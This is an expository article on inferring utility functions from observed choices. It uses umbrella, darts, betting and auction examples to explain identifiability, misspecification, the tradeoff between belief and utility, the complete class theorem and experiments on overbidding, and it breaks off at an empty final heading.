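# Inferring utility functions from behaviour: why wrong ones can fit well, and how inverse decision theory tests a model's assumptions

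## How a utility function is inferred from behaviour

A utility function assigns each possible outcome of a choice a number representing how good that outcome is for the person or agent choosing. Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists use these functions to explain and predict behaviour. Researchers can't observe a person's utility function directly, so they usually infer it from what the person does. In economics this is called the study of revealed preferences, and in machine learning, where the behaviour is typically a long sequence of actions, it is called inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse decision theory is the search for the utilities and beliefs that would make a given behaviour optimal. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) traces the idea to earlier work on doctors who decide about treatment from a few test results.

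An agent's choices depend not only on its utility function but also on its beliefs, its mistakes and how it makes decisions. A wrong assumption about any of these other factors can cause errors in the inferred utility function.

### From utilities to choices

An agent chooses an action, but it rarely controls exactly what happens next. Write p(x | a) for the probability of outcome x if the agent takes action a, and U(x) for the utility of that outcome. The expected utility of the action is then

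EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) · U(x),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes that might follow. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the largest sum. Maximising in this way is one example of a decision rule, which is whatever procedure turns utilities and beliefs into a choice. Researchers on perception and movement often prefer a loss function (or "cost function", which means the same), the negative of a utility function. Their agents minimise expected loss, which comes to the same thing.

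The neuroscientist Konrad Körding explained the idea with darts in a 2007 review of decision theory for the journal *Science*. If a player only wants points, the scores on the board are the utilities, and the best spot is the triple 20, worth 60. But the player only chooses where to aim, and the dart lands somewhere nearby. The 20 sits between the 5 and the 1, so a small miss can lose most of the points.

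Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, calculated how a player's best target depends on the scatter of their darts. They modelled the scatter as a normal distribution around the point of aim and computed the average score for every such point. With equal scatter in all directions, the triple 20 is the best target only up to a standard deviation of 1.6 cm. Beyond that, the best aim jumps to the triple 19, and as the scatter grows further it moves in an arc towards the bull's eye. Adjusting the aim in this way gains up to 7.5 points per three darts over always aiming at the triple 20. A player whose darts spread twice as far sideways as up and down should switch from the triple 20 once the vertical spread passes 0.9 cm. So two players who want the same thing can do best by aiming at different places.

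In darts the uncertainty lies in the player's own arm. In many other decisions it concerns the state of the world, and there the agent needs a way to learn from evidence. Suppose it rains on 20% of days in some town. That figure is a resident's prior, the probability she gives to rain before looking outside. Suppose also that dark morning clouds appear on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. These two numbers are the likelihood: how probable the evidence is in each state of the world. Bayes's rule combines them:

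p(rain | clouds) = p(clouds | rain) · p(rain) / p(clouds).

Out of 100 days, 16 are rainy with dark clouds and 16 are dry with dark clouds, so when she sees dark clouds, she should put the chance of rain at 50%. This is her posterior, which gives the probabilities used in the expected-utility sum.

### From choices back to utilities

A woman takes an umbrella whenever the forecast gives at least a 30% chance of rain, and otherwise leaves it at home. The reverse problem is to infer from these choices how much she minds getting wet.

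Let C be the disutility to her of carrying the umbrella, rain or shine, and let L be the disutility of getting wet. If she believes it will rain with probability p, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected disutility of p · L, while taking it has a disutility of C. She should take it when p is at least C/L. If she believes the forecast, her switch at 30% means C/L is 0.3, so carrying the umbrella is 0.3 times as bad for her as getting wet.

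Laidlaw and Russell prove a general version of this result. A decision with two actions and two possible states of the world has four losses, one for each combination. If the right action in each state always has a lower loss than the wrong one, the four losses reduce to a single number between 0 and 1, and the best rule is to act once the posterior probability reaches that number. In the umbrella example, the number is C/L. An analyst who watches enough decisions can infer the number from the probability at which the person switches actions. The proof assumes that the decision maker and the analyst both know the true probabilities.

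Suppose she has been soaked too often to trust the forecast, and when she hears 30% she thinks 50%. Then her switching point implies that C/L is 0.5, and the umbrella bothers her much more than the first account implied. She may also hear 10% as 21% and 60% as 78%. As long as she takes a higher forecast to mean rain is more likely, she still switches at a forecast of 30%, so both accounts fit every choice she makes.

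People interpret the same forecast differently. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that phrase means. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers gave the meteorologists' reading, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, the most common answer was that it will rain for 30% of the time. The interviewers also asked how high the probability of rain would have to be for people to take an umbrella on an errand of about an hour. The average was 55.9% for people who gave the meteorologists' reading, 53.5% for those who thought the figure meant a share of the time, and 50.6% for those who thought it meant a share of the region.

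These thresholds are close together, but the people who hold them could still differ in how much they mind the rain. Someone who expects rain for 30% of the day is sure that it will rain, and if she pictures scattered showers, she may reasonably put the chance of rain during her errand well above 30%. An analyst who overlooks this might conclude that everyone minds the rain about equally.

Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021) make the same inference in dollars in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*. They surveyed nearly 500 firms around Dallas and Fort Worth about tornado warnings. To estimate how much damage a firm could prevent by stopping work to protect its property, they divided the cost of responding by the probability at which the firm responds. The average response cost was about $12,930, so the inferred preventable loss for a firm that acts at 25% is about $51,700.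 The same behaviour implies a different loss if the firm interprets the probability differently. If it hears 25% as 50%, the figure halves. If it allows for the fact that a tornado damages only about one square mile of the 68 that this kind of warning covers, as Howard and colleagues do elsewhere in their calculation, the figure rises to about $3.5 million.

### Fit, identifiability and misspecification

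To compare models, researchers need a measure of how well each one fits. The usual measure is the probability that the model gives to the choices people actually made. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, write it as a sum of logarithms:

LL = Σ log p(choice t | what came before choice t, the model's parameters).

Statisticians call this the log-likelihood. "Likelihood" is the same word used in Bayes's rule, but here the analyst is weighing the person's behaviour as evidence. A model that gives each choice on 100 umbrella mornings a probability of one half scores about −69. Both accounts of the woman predict every choice with certainty, so both score 0, the highest possible score.

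A high score on the data used to fit a model proves little by itself. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter for each choice, set to whatever the person chose, which fits perfectly but cannot predict any new choice. The standard remedy is to fit the model on some of the data and score it on the rest, the held-out data, where a model that has only memorised the choices will do badly. Held-out data cannot separate the two accounts in the umbrella example, however many mornings it covers, because for any given forecast both predict the same choice.

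*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two problems that may have arisen here. A component of a model is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine its value. If the analyst leaves the woman's beliefs open, the ratio C/L is not identifiable from her umbrella habits, because 0.3 and 0.5 both remain possible however long the analyst watches her. A model is misspecified if its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. If the analyst assumes that she believes the forecast when she doesn't, the model is misspecified, and with enough data its estimate of C/L will converge on the false value 0.3.

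Solving the first problem often causes the second. For example, the ratio is identifiable because the analyst assumes that she trusts the forecast. The analyst has to assume something. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) cites a known impossibility result that nothing useful can be inferred from behaviour alone if there are no restrictions on the agent's goals or on how it plans. In the paper's framework, the analyst therefore fixes some parts of the model in advance and learns the others from the data.

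### Körding's claim, and what "wrong" means

Körding wrote in his 2007 review that "good fits to behavior may be obtained with wrong utility functions", and he thought this happened frequently. The remark followed an experiment on how people trade off the strength of a force against its duration, which had revealed a more complicated utility function than those used in earlier models. He therefore proposed that researchers could use inverse decision theory to look for assumptions that fail, instead of treating the inferred utility function as the final result.

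According to Tibshirani, Price and Taylor, in *A Statistician Plays Darts*, most players aim at the triple 20 whatever their skill. Suppose an analyst infers the utilities of a weak player who does this, assuming that she knows how widely her darts scatter and aims as well as possible. Her utilities can't match the official scores, because she would score more on average by aiming elsewhere. The triple 20 might come out as worth more to her than its 60 points, for instance. This is a reason to re-examine the model. She may overrate her accuracy or copy the professionals on television, or she may just love hitting the triple 20, in which case the odd-looking utility function is right. The mismatch shows that some part of the original model was false, but not which part. Körding also warned that some utility function, prior or likelihood will always make the behaviour optimal, so finding one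 is no evidence that it is correct.

In his sentence, "wrong" can mean that an inferred utility function differs from the one the agent acts on, or that it fails to predict what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose the woman's umbrella breaks and its replacement is twice as much bother to carry. On the first account, C/L rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and she will now take the umbrella only if the forecast chance of rain is at least 60%. On the second, it rises from 0.5 to 1, and she will leave the umbrella at home unless she is certain of rain. At least one of the two functions is wrong in both senses, but no one could have observed the second kind of error while she kept the old umbrella.

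Which sense matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate note that someone who only wants a machine to imitate a demonstrator can accept false preferences, as long as they help with the imitation. Someone who wants to understand what a person wants needs the true ones. Körding similarly points out that a neuroscientist who searches the brain for signals of a utility function that plays no part in behaviour may miss the things that do.

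### What every inference assumes

Inferring utility from behaviour always requires assumptions, stated or unstated, about which options the agent considered, what it believed, how noise affected the observed behaviour, what decision rule the agent followed, and what form its utility function can take.

A choice is informative only relative to the options the agent passed over, and those options are easy to overlook. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping and misses a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

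The utility function inferred from a person's choices depends on what the person is assumed to believe. This problem looks smaller in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the probabilities and payoffs. Research on perception usually assumes that the observer's prior and cost function are the same as the experimenter's. In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev and Denison (2018) say they think this assumption is probably false in complicated experiments.

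People are inconsistent, so the analyst needs a model of noise. If the woman sometimes leaves her umbrella at home on a 35% forecast, the analyst must decide whether she slipped or her threshold is higher. A common choice is the softmax rule, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β · U), where U is the option's utility (or expected utility). At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it picks the best option almost every time. Under this rule, mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. Perceptual tasks also involve sensory noise, which is random variation in the observer's internal measurement of a stimulus. Researchers usually assume this noise is normally distributed.

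The assumed decision rule is usually expected-utility maximisation, perhaps with noise. But the woman may not be weighing anything. Her phone might show a rain cloud when the chance of rain is 30% or higher, and she might take the umbrella when she sees the cloud. Her threshold would then reflect the app designer's choice.

Finally, the analyst must assume a form for the utility function, meaning which features of an outcome it can depend on and how. The umbrella calculation assumed that the umbrella keeps her completely dry and is equally annoying to carry in all weathers. The tornado calculation counts only property as preventable loss, although Howard and colleagues note that firms also act to protect customers and staff. If a firm stops work at 25% mainly for the sake of its staff, the calculation will overestimate the value of its equipment.

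## Which different explanations fit any given behaviour equally well

Two explanations of the same behaviour can differ in ways that no amount of data will reveal. Some differences are only a matter of units, but others change what the analyst concludes about a person's wants or beliefs.

### Changes of scale

The woman with the umbrella faces three outcomes: staying dry with her hands free, staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and getting wet. We can assign them utilities of 10, 7 and 0. Compared with the first outcome, carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 3 and getting wet lowers it by 10, so C/L is 0.3.

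If she chose only between outcomes that were certain, the analyst would learn only how she ranks them. Any increasing transformation of the utilities, which keeps them in the same order, would fit her choices equally well. For example, squaring them gives 100, 49 and 0, which still ranks free hands above an umbrella and an umbrella above a soaking.

Choices under risk reveal more, because squaring the utilities can change them. With the squared utilities, C/L is 51/100, so she would wait for a forecast of 51% rather than 30% before taking the umbrella. Only positive linear transformations, which replace U with a · U + b for some positive a, preserve every choice between lotteries. Each action's expected utility becomes a · EU + b, so the best action is still the best. For example, doubling the original utilities and adding 5 gives 25, 19 and 5, and C/L is 6/20, which is still 0.3.

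A utility of zero therefore has no special meaning, and neither does the statement that one outcome is twice as good as another. Ratios of differences, such as C/L, are meaningful. The analyst also cannot compare utilities between people. If one person's utilities run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 100, that is no evidence that the second person cares more.

Under the softmax rule, an observer can't separate the scale of an agent's utilities from the noise in its choices. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves the product β · U unchanged, so the probability of every choice stays the same. An agent with strong preferences that chooses carelessly can therefore behave exactly like one with weak preferences that chooses carefully.

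### Trading stakes against beliefs

The ambiguity between utility and belief is more serious, because different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, imagines a man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, who may recover within a year. An analyst wants to learn from his wife's bets how likely she thinks recovery is. She loves her husband, and extra money would be worth more to her if he were well enough to enjoy it with her.

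Suppose she thinks he is as likely to recover as not, and a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he does. A bet that pays x dollars if he recovers and y dollars if he doesn't has an expected utility of

0.5 · 3 · x + 0.5 · 1 · y = 1.5x + 0.5y.

Suppose instead that she puts his chances at 75% and values a dollar equally whether or not he recovers. The expected utility of the same bet is then 0.75x + 0.25y, half the previous figure, so she ranks all bets in the same order. Either way, she would give up $90 payable if he stays paralysed for anything over $30 payable if he recovers.

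Her bets reveal only the product of two things for each state of the world: how probable it is and how much money matters to her in it. Tsakas gives the general rule. Let μ(s) be her probability for state s and u(s, x) her utility for receiving x in that state. Pick any other probabilities μ′(s), as long as none of them is zero, and replace her utilities with

u′(s, x) = u(s, x) · μ(s) / μ′(s).

The products of probability and utility stay the same, so the expected utility of every bet does too. Even a complete record of her preferences among bets would therefore fit any belief about his recovery short of certainty. None of her bets affects which state occurs, so the analyst can also add a different constant to her utility in each state, and therefore can't tell from her bets whether she wants him to recover.

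Perception adds a third component to the trade. In a typical experiment, a stimulus s produces a noisy measurement x inside the observer, who then reports an estimate ŝ. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, write the best estimate as the ŝ that minimises

∫ q(x | s) · q(s) · L(s, ŝ) ds,

where q(x | s) is the observer's likelihood, q(s) the prior and L the loss function. All three multiply each other inside the integral. The analyst can therefore multiply the prior by one function of the stimulus, φ₁(s), the likelihood by another, φ₂(s), and the loss by a third, φ₃(s). If φ₁(s) · φ₂(s) · φ₃(s) is the same positive constant for every s, the best estimate doesn't change.

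The umbrella example shows how this works with only two states. Suppose the woman has no forecast and goes by the clouds. Her rule of taking the umbrella once the chance of rain reaches C/L can also be written in terms of odds. She takes it when

(odds of rain) · (L − C) / C

is at least 1. Call this product the case for the umbrella. The fraction (L − C) / C measures how strongly the stakes favour taking it. The table gives three accounts of her, beginning with the figures used earlier for the town's weather.

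| Account | Prior chance of rain | Dark clouds on rainy days | Dark clouds on dry days | C/L | Case for the umbrella, dark morning | Case for the umbrella, clear morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.30 | 2.33 | 0.15 |
| Prior and likelihood changed | 33% | 93% | 47% | 0.30 | 2.33 | 0.15 |
| Prior and loss changed | 33% | 80% | 20% | 0.46 | 2.33 | 0.15 |

Changing the prior doubles the odds of rain. To offset this, either the clouds must count for half as much as evidence, or the stakes must favour the umbrella half as strongly. On any given morning, the case for the umbrella is then equally strong under all three accounts, so her choices can't distinguish them. She expects dark clouds on 32% of mornings in the original account, 62% if the evidence changes and 40% if the stakes change, but she never has to act on that expectation.

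Perception researchers deal with this by limiting the shapes the components can take. Acerbi and colleagues list several ways to justify the limits. The analyst can derive the likelihood from a model of sensory noise, assume that the observer adopts the loss function built into the experiment's rewards, or measure some components separately. In their own model, the loss depends only on the size of the error on the observer's internal scale, so errors of the same size on that scale count equally for every stimulus.

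Such limits don't always suffice. Acerbi and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people reproduce time intervals of roughly half a second to just over a second, and asked how well an analyst could recover their priors. The recovered priors were generally too narrow, because the analyst could not fully separate noise in the senses from noise in the hand. Treating the hand's noise as known from another experiment solved most of the problem. But in a simulated study of speed perception, the analyst recovered the prior fairly reliably.

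### Why Savage's theorem gives unique probabilities

Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if someone's preferences among bets satisfy certain axioms, she behaves as though she were maximising expected utility. Her bets determine a single set of probabilities, but only if we assume that her utility doesn't depend on the state of the world. Of all the explanations that fit the wife's bets, this assumption selects the one in which a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers, which puts her belief at 75%. If she really thinks his chances are even, that figure is wrong. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that the choices alone don't make the probabilities unique.

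Two analysts can both assume that utility is independent of the state and still infer different probabilities from the same choices, because it isn't clear what should stay constant from state to state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed this in 1990 with dollars and yen. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen next month, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar only if the rate is 100 and receiving one only if it is 150. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is equally useful to him in both cases will conclude that he thinks the two rates are equally likely. But the trader must also be indifferent between 100 yen at the lower rate and 150 yen at the higher one, so an analyst who assumes that a yen is equally useful in both cases will conclude that he gives the lower rate a 60% chance.

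The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to Savage, using a version of the story about the ill spouse. Savage replied that the problem was serious, but "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Whether this matters depends on how the probabilities will be used. Tsakas notes that much of the theoretical literature treats a belief as a parameter in a model of choice, without much concern for whether anyone holds it. If the model only has to summarise a person's bets, 75% is good enough, but the number can mislead when used for another purpose. Tsakas gives the example of research that combines women's stated chances of becoming pregnant with their choice of contraceptive to infer how much they want to avoid pregnancy and how they would respond to a new policy. The women care whether they get pregnant, so if researchers elicit those beliefs with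 bets, the measured chances may already include some of the preference the researchers want to infer.

Several remedies add information that ordinary bets don't supply. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) adds the person's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. Suppose the wife says that if her husband's chance of recovery were 40%, she would value a dollar payable on his recovery as much as two dollars payable if he stays paralysed. The 40 to 60 odds alone would make the dollar on recovery worth only two-thirds of a dollar on paralysis, so money must matter three times as much to her if he recovers. In her actual bets, she values a dollar on recovery as much as three dollars on paralysis. The difference in how much money matters to her explains that whole ratio, so she must think his chances are even.

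However, nobody can make her a real offer at a probability she doesn't believe in. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000), the 1983 axioms also don't guarantee a unique answer, because they depend on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, but a related set of axioms by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one.

Tsakas's own remedy needs only real bets. The husband enters a drug trial, and his wife knows he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which he took. The analyst first offers her bets on whether he took the drug, which pay only if he recovers. Because all the money arrives in the same state of health, the extra value she places on money in that state affects every payment equally and doesn't change which bets she prefers. Her choices therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is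 that he took the drug, given that he recovers. A second set of bets, which pay only if he stays paralysed, reveals how likely she thinks it is given that outcome.

Suppose the answers are 60% and one-third. Her overall chance that he took the drug has to be 50%, and the two answers average to 50% only if she gives recovery a probability of 62.5%. By Bayes's rule, her probability of recovery if he got the placebo is then

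0.625 · 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.5,

which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a drug. The method still rests on an assumption, namely that she doesn't care about the treatment for its own sake. This is easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not he recovers, though a drug with nasty side effects would spoil it.

An older approach relies on people being able to influence the state, as the wife could if she were able to pay for better care. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) argues against the common view that the problem can be solved only in such cases.

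### The complete class theorem

Under every account so far, the person's behaviour is optimal. A theorem that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald helps explain why such accounts are easy to find.

Consider the four rules the woman could follow if she has only the clouds to go by. With C = 0.3, L = 1 and the original figures for the clouds, her expected loss is:

| Rule | If it rains | If it stays dry |
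|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Never take it | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Take it on dark mornings | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Take it on clear mornings | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Statisticians call a rule's expected loss in a given state its risk. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Taking the umbrella only on clear mornings is inadmissible, because taking it only on dark ones has lower risk whether or not it rains. The other three rules are admissible.

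If there are finitely many states and all risks are finite, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior, under mild technical conditions. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, give a short geometric proof. Each rule is represented by a point whose coordinates are its risks in the different states. An agent can choose between two rules at random, so the points between any two rules are also available, and the points form a convex region. The admissible rules lie on its lower edge. For any point on that edge, there is a straight line through it (or a hyperplane, with more than two states) that has the whole region on or above it. The line's slope gives each state a non-negative weight. Scaled to add up to one, these weights form a prior under which no rule has a lower average risk than the rule at that point.

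Even when the loss function is fixed, more than one prior can explain the same behaviour. Taking the umbrella on dark mornings is optimal for any prior chance of rain between about 10% and 63%.

With infinitely many states, the result needs stronger conditions and can fail without them. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews versions that require the set of states to be compact and the losses or risks to vary continuously. When states are described by a few numbers, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its own boundary. As an example of failure, suppose someone estimates an unknown number by reporting a single measurement of it with normally distributed noise. Under squared-error loss, this rule is admissible, but no prior makes it optimal. The prior would have to be spread evenly over the whole number line, and no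 probability distribution has that shape. The more general versions therefore establish only that an admissible rule is either optimal for some prior or a limit of rules that are.

Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, apply the theorem to the inverse problem in neuroscience and psychology. They conclude that the problem has a solution, since every admissible rule is optimal under some pair of prior and loss function, but that the solution is never unique. The first conclusion requires the conditions above. The second holds whether or not the theorem applies, because a change in the prior can be offset by a change in the loss function.

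When the analyst can also choose the loss function, even inadmissible behaviour is easy to explain. If the woman doesn't mind rain and uses her umbrella as a parasol, she is right to take it only on clear mornings. Körding's warning about such explanations therefore applies to inadmissible behaviour too.

Daunizeau and colleagues propose that researchers use what they already know about the structure of the problem to set their own priors on the unknown parameters. This can produce a single best answer. But when two explanations give every observed choice the same probability, the data don't change the researcher's relative confidence in them. Any preference between them comes from the researcher's priors, so those priors need their own justification.

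### Wanting the opposite

Everyone described so far pursues what they want. If the analyst doesn't assume this or any other decision rule, almost any utility function can fit the behaviour. Someone with utility function R who always picks the option with the highest utility acts exactly like someone with utility function −R who always picks the option with the lowest. For example, the woman with the umbrella might love being wet and weighed down, but always choose the option she likes least.

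This is hard to rule out on principle. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe an agent as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For instance, the woman's reward might always be zero, with a planner that takes the umbrella at 30% regardless of reward. Or she might get a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises immediate reward.

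Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, but this preference doesn't eliminate the silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function generates the person's behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. A silly pair needs only that shortest program plus a few lines, such as "the reward is zero", so it is close to the simplest explanation available. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

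They prove this for any programming language that can express these basic operations briefly, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the silly ones. They argue that a sensible account of a person must contain a lot of information about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that centuries of attempts have produced no simple method for separating goals from mistakes.

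These arguments show that the sensible account is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. A person's real goals and habits of thought might be the shortest way to describe what that person does. The silly explanations, which start from the behaviour, would then be slightly longer. But the explanations that use R and −R would still differ in length by only a few characters of code, and a difference that small can depend on the programming language.

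The better reply is that nobody has to rely on simplicity alone. People often judge what others want, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about one another that go beyond simplicity and didn't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would let an analyst infer the rest from data.

Most models of choice already contain such an assumption. Under the softmax rule, a positive β means that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Reversing the signs of both β and the utility function U gives identical choice probabilities, so when researchers require β to be positive, they exclude the contrary woman by assumption. This is very reasonable, but her choices can't confirm it. Asking her what she prefers helps only if the analyst also assumes that she usually means what she says.

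Excluding exact opposites still leaves many possible explanations. Systematic mistakes, such as always underestimating how long a job will take, can look like preferences even if the person usually chooses well. The analyst needs further assumptions to tell the two apart.

### Which equivalences do harm

Two explanations that fit all the data so far may still predict different behaviour when the person's beliefs, the stakes or the options change. If they predict the same behaviour, choosing the wrong explanation won't affect the prediction.

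If a person maximises expected utility, any positive linear transformation of their utility function fits their behaviour as well as the original. Other increasing transformations are guaranteed to do so only when every outcome is certain. For example, squaring non-negative utilities can change which option has the highest expected utility when some options are gambles.

When two accounts differ in both beliefs and stakes, a change that multiplies the odds or the stakes by the same factor on both leaves them tied, while one that sets the belief to a known value can separate them. The wife in the earlier example either gives her husband's recovery a 50% chance and values money three times as much if he recovers, or gives it a 75% chance and values money equally either way. Suppose a test result comes back that is twice as likely if he is going to recover. Her odds of recovery double on both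 accounts, so they still agree about every bet. Doubling all the payments she would receive if he recovers doesn't separate them either. But suppose a doctor she trusts completely tells her that his chance of recovery is 90%. Now the accounts differ only in how she values money. If money matters three times as much to her when he recovers, $10 payable on his recovery is worth as much to her as $270 payable if he stays paralysed. If money matters equally, it is worth only as much as $90.

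Repeated choices offer another way to separate belief from utility. In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) proves that an analyst can identify both people's beliefs and their state-dependent utilities from how often they choose each option, if the analyst observes those frequencies under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. The three accounts in the cloud table predict the same choice on any given morning, but they imply different frequencies of dark mornings. If the woman's expectations about the weather are accurate, an analyst could therefore separate the accounts by counting how often she takes her umbrella. Tsakas points out that this kind of evidence isn't available for an event that happens once, such as one man's recovery. For perceptual tasks, Hahn, Wang and Wei have worked out conditions under which an analyst can identify an observer's prior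 and loss function.

In long sequences of decisions, still more reward functions produce the same optimal behaviour, but an analyst can often narrow them down by observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments. Even these observations can't distinguish someone who maximises R from someone who minimises −R, because both do the same thing under any beliefs, stakes and options. A researcher who only wants to predict the woman's behaviour can ignore the difference, but it matters greatly to someone who wants to help her. An assistant that took her utility function to be −R and tried to maximise it for her would hide her umbrella whenever it was likely to rain.

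## Why a utility function that makes different predictions can still fit

A wrong utility function may fit only because nobody has observed the person in a situation where its predictions would fail. Right and wrong functions often make nearly the same predictions about the behaviour that researchers usually record.

### Flat payoffs near the best choice

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Experimenters tell each bidder how much cash the prize is worth to them, so a winner with value v who bids b earns v − b. A higher bid wins more often but earns less when it wins.

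Suppose there are four bidders, whose values are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and three of them bid three-quarters of their value. The fourth wins with a bid of b (up to 0.75) if all three rivals have values below 4b/3, which has probability (4b/3)³. If her utility for a profit is that profit raised to the power r, her expected utility is

(4b/3)³ · (v − b)^r,

which is largest at b = 3v/(3 + r). If r is 1, she is risk-neutral and cares only about her average profit. If r is below 1, she is risk-averse and will give up some average profit for a better chance of winning. With a value of 0.8, she should bid 0.60 if r is 1 and 0.64 if r is 0.75.

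| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if she wins | Average profit | Loss compared with bidding 0.60 | Exponent r that makes the bid optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 33% | 0.28 | 0.0933 | 8.9% | 1.62 |
| 0.56 | 42% | 0.24 | 0.0999 | 2.4% | 1.29 |
| 0.60 | 51% | 0.20 | 0.1024 | none | 1.00 |
| 0.64 | 62% | 0.16 | 0.0994 | 2.9% | 0.75 |
| 0.68 | 75% | 0.12 | 0.0894 | 12.7% | 0.53 |

An analyst who sees a bid of 0.64 and assumes that the bidder maximises exactly will infer an exponent of 0.75. But a risk-neutral bidder who carelessly bid 0.64 would lose only 2.9% of her average profit, or 3 cents if values run up to $10. Any bid from about $5.56 to $6.40 comes within 3 cents of the best one, and the exponents inferred from those bids range from 0.75 to a risk-seeking 1.3.

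This happens because the payoff curve is flat at its peak. A small error reduces the payoff in proportion to the square of the error, but shifts the inferred exponent roughly in proportion to the error itself. A bid of 0.62 is half as far from the optimum as 0.64 and reduces the payoff by only a quarter as much (0.7%), but it moves the exponent to 0.87, about half as far from 1 as a bid of 0.64 does.

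The economists James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker ran many such auctions in the 1980s. People persistently bid more than a risk-neutral bidder should (Grimm and Engelmann, 2004, *Overbidding in First Price Private Value Auctions Revisited*). Cox, Smith and Walker attributed this to risk aversion, and a model with constant exponents fitted their data from several experiments.

Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that experimenters had compared people's bids with the predicted bids, when it was more natural to ask how much expected payoff people lost by bidding differently. By that measure, he concluded, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple models. Harrison (1994), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, restated the point as a requirement that the best choice pay more than the alternatives by some threshold, enough to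 make up for the effort of finding it. He argued that many experiments fail this test even if the threshold is plausibly small.

The *American Economic Review* published several replies to Harrison in 1992. Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions: Comment*, pointed out that the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so Harrison couldn't call a loss of utility "small". They also objected to his use of median losses. A median bid rarely wins, so changing it hardly affects anyone's expected payoff, and the median loss can be small even when a few losses are large.

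In one series of their experiments, bidders earned an average of $22.48, while risk-neutral bidding would have earned $48.42. If the $48.42 assumes that everyone bids less at once, the difference overstates what any one bidder could gain by bidding less alone. In the worked example, if all four bidders offer 80% of their values instead of 75%, the winner's profit falls by a fifth. But a risk-neutral bidder who went back to 75% alone would raise their expected profit by only about 3%.

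Their better evidence came from raising the stakes. Under the softmax rule, bidders make an error less often when it loses them more money, so larger payoffs should have moved bids towards the risk-neutral prediction. But tripling the payoffs had no significant effect, and in experiments that multiplied them by up to 20, bids were slightly further above the prediction, though not significantly. A bidder with a constant exponent should not respond to larger payoffs, because the multiplier scales the expected utility of every bid equally. However, Cox and Sadiraj (2018), in *Incentives*, note that larger payoffs may not help someone who has misunderstood the task without realising it.

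In his reply, Daniel Friedman pointed out another gap in Harrison's argument. Flat payoffs explain why people miss the best bid, but not why they keep missing it on the same side. In the table, bidding 0.04 too little costs slightly less than bidding 0.04 too much, so carelessness alone should produce at least as many low bids as high ones.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, tested this with two auctions that had the same equilibrium but different costs of deviating from it. People overbid in both, and more often where overbidding cost less. A model with both noise and risk aversion fit the bids closely. So Harrison was right that the cost of an error matters, but carelessness alone didn't explain the overbidding.

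### Symmetric uncertainty

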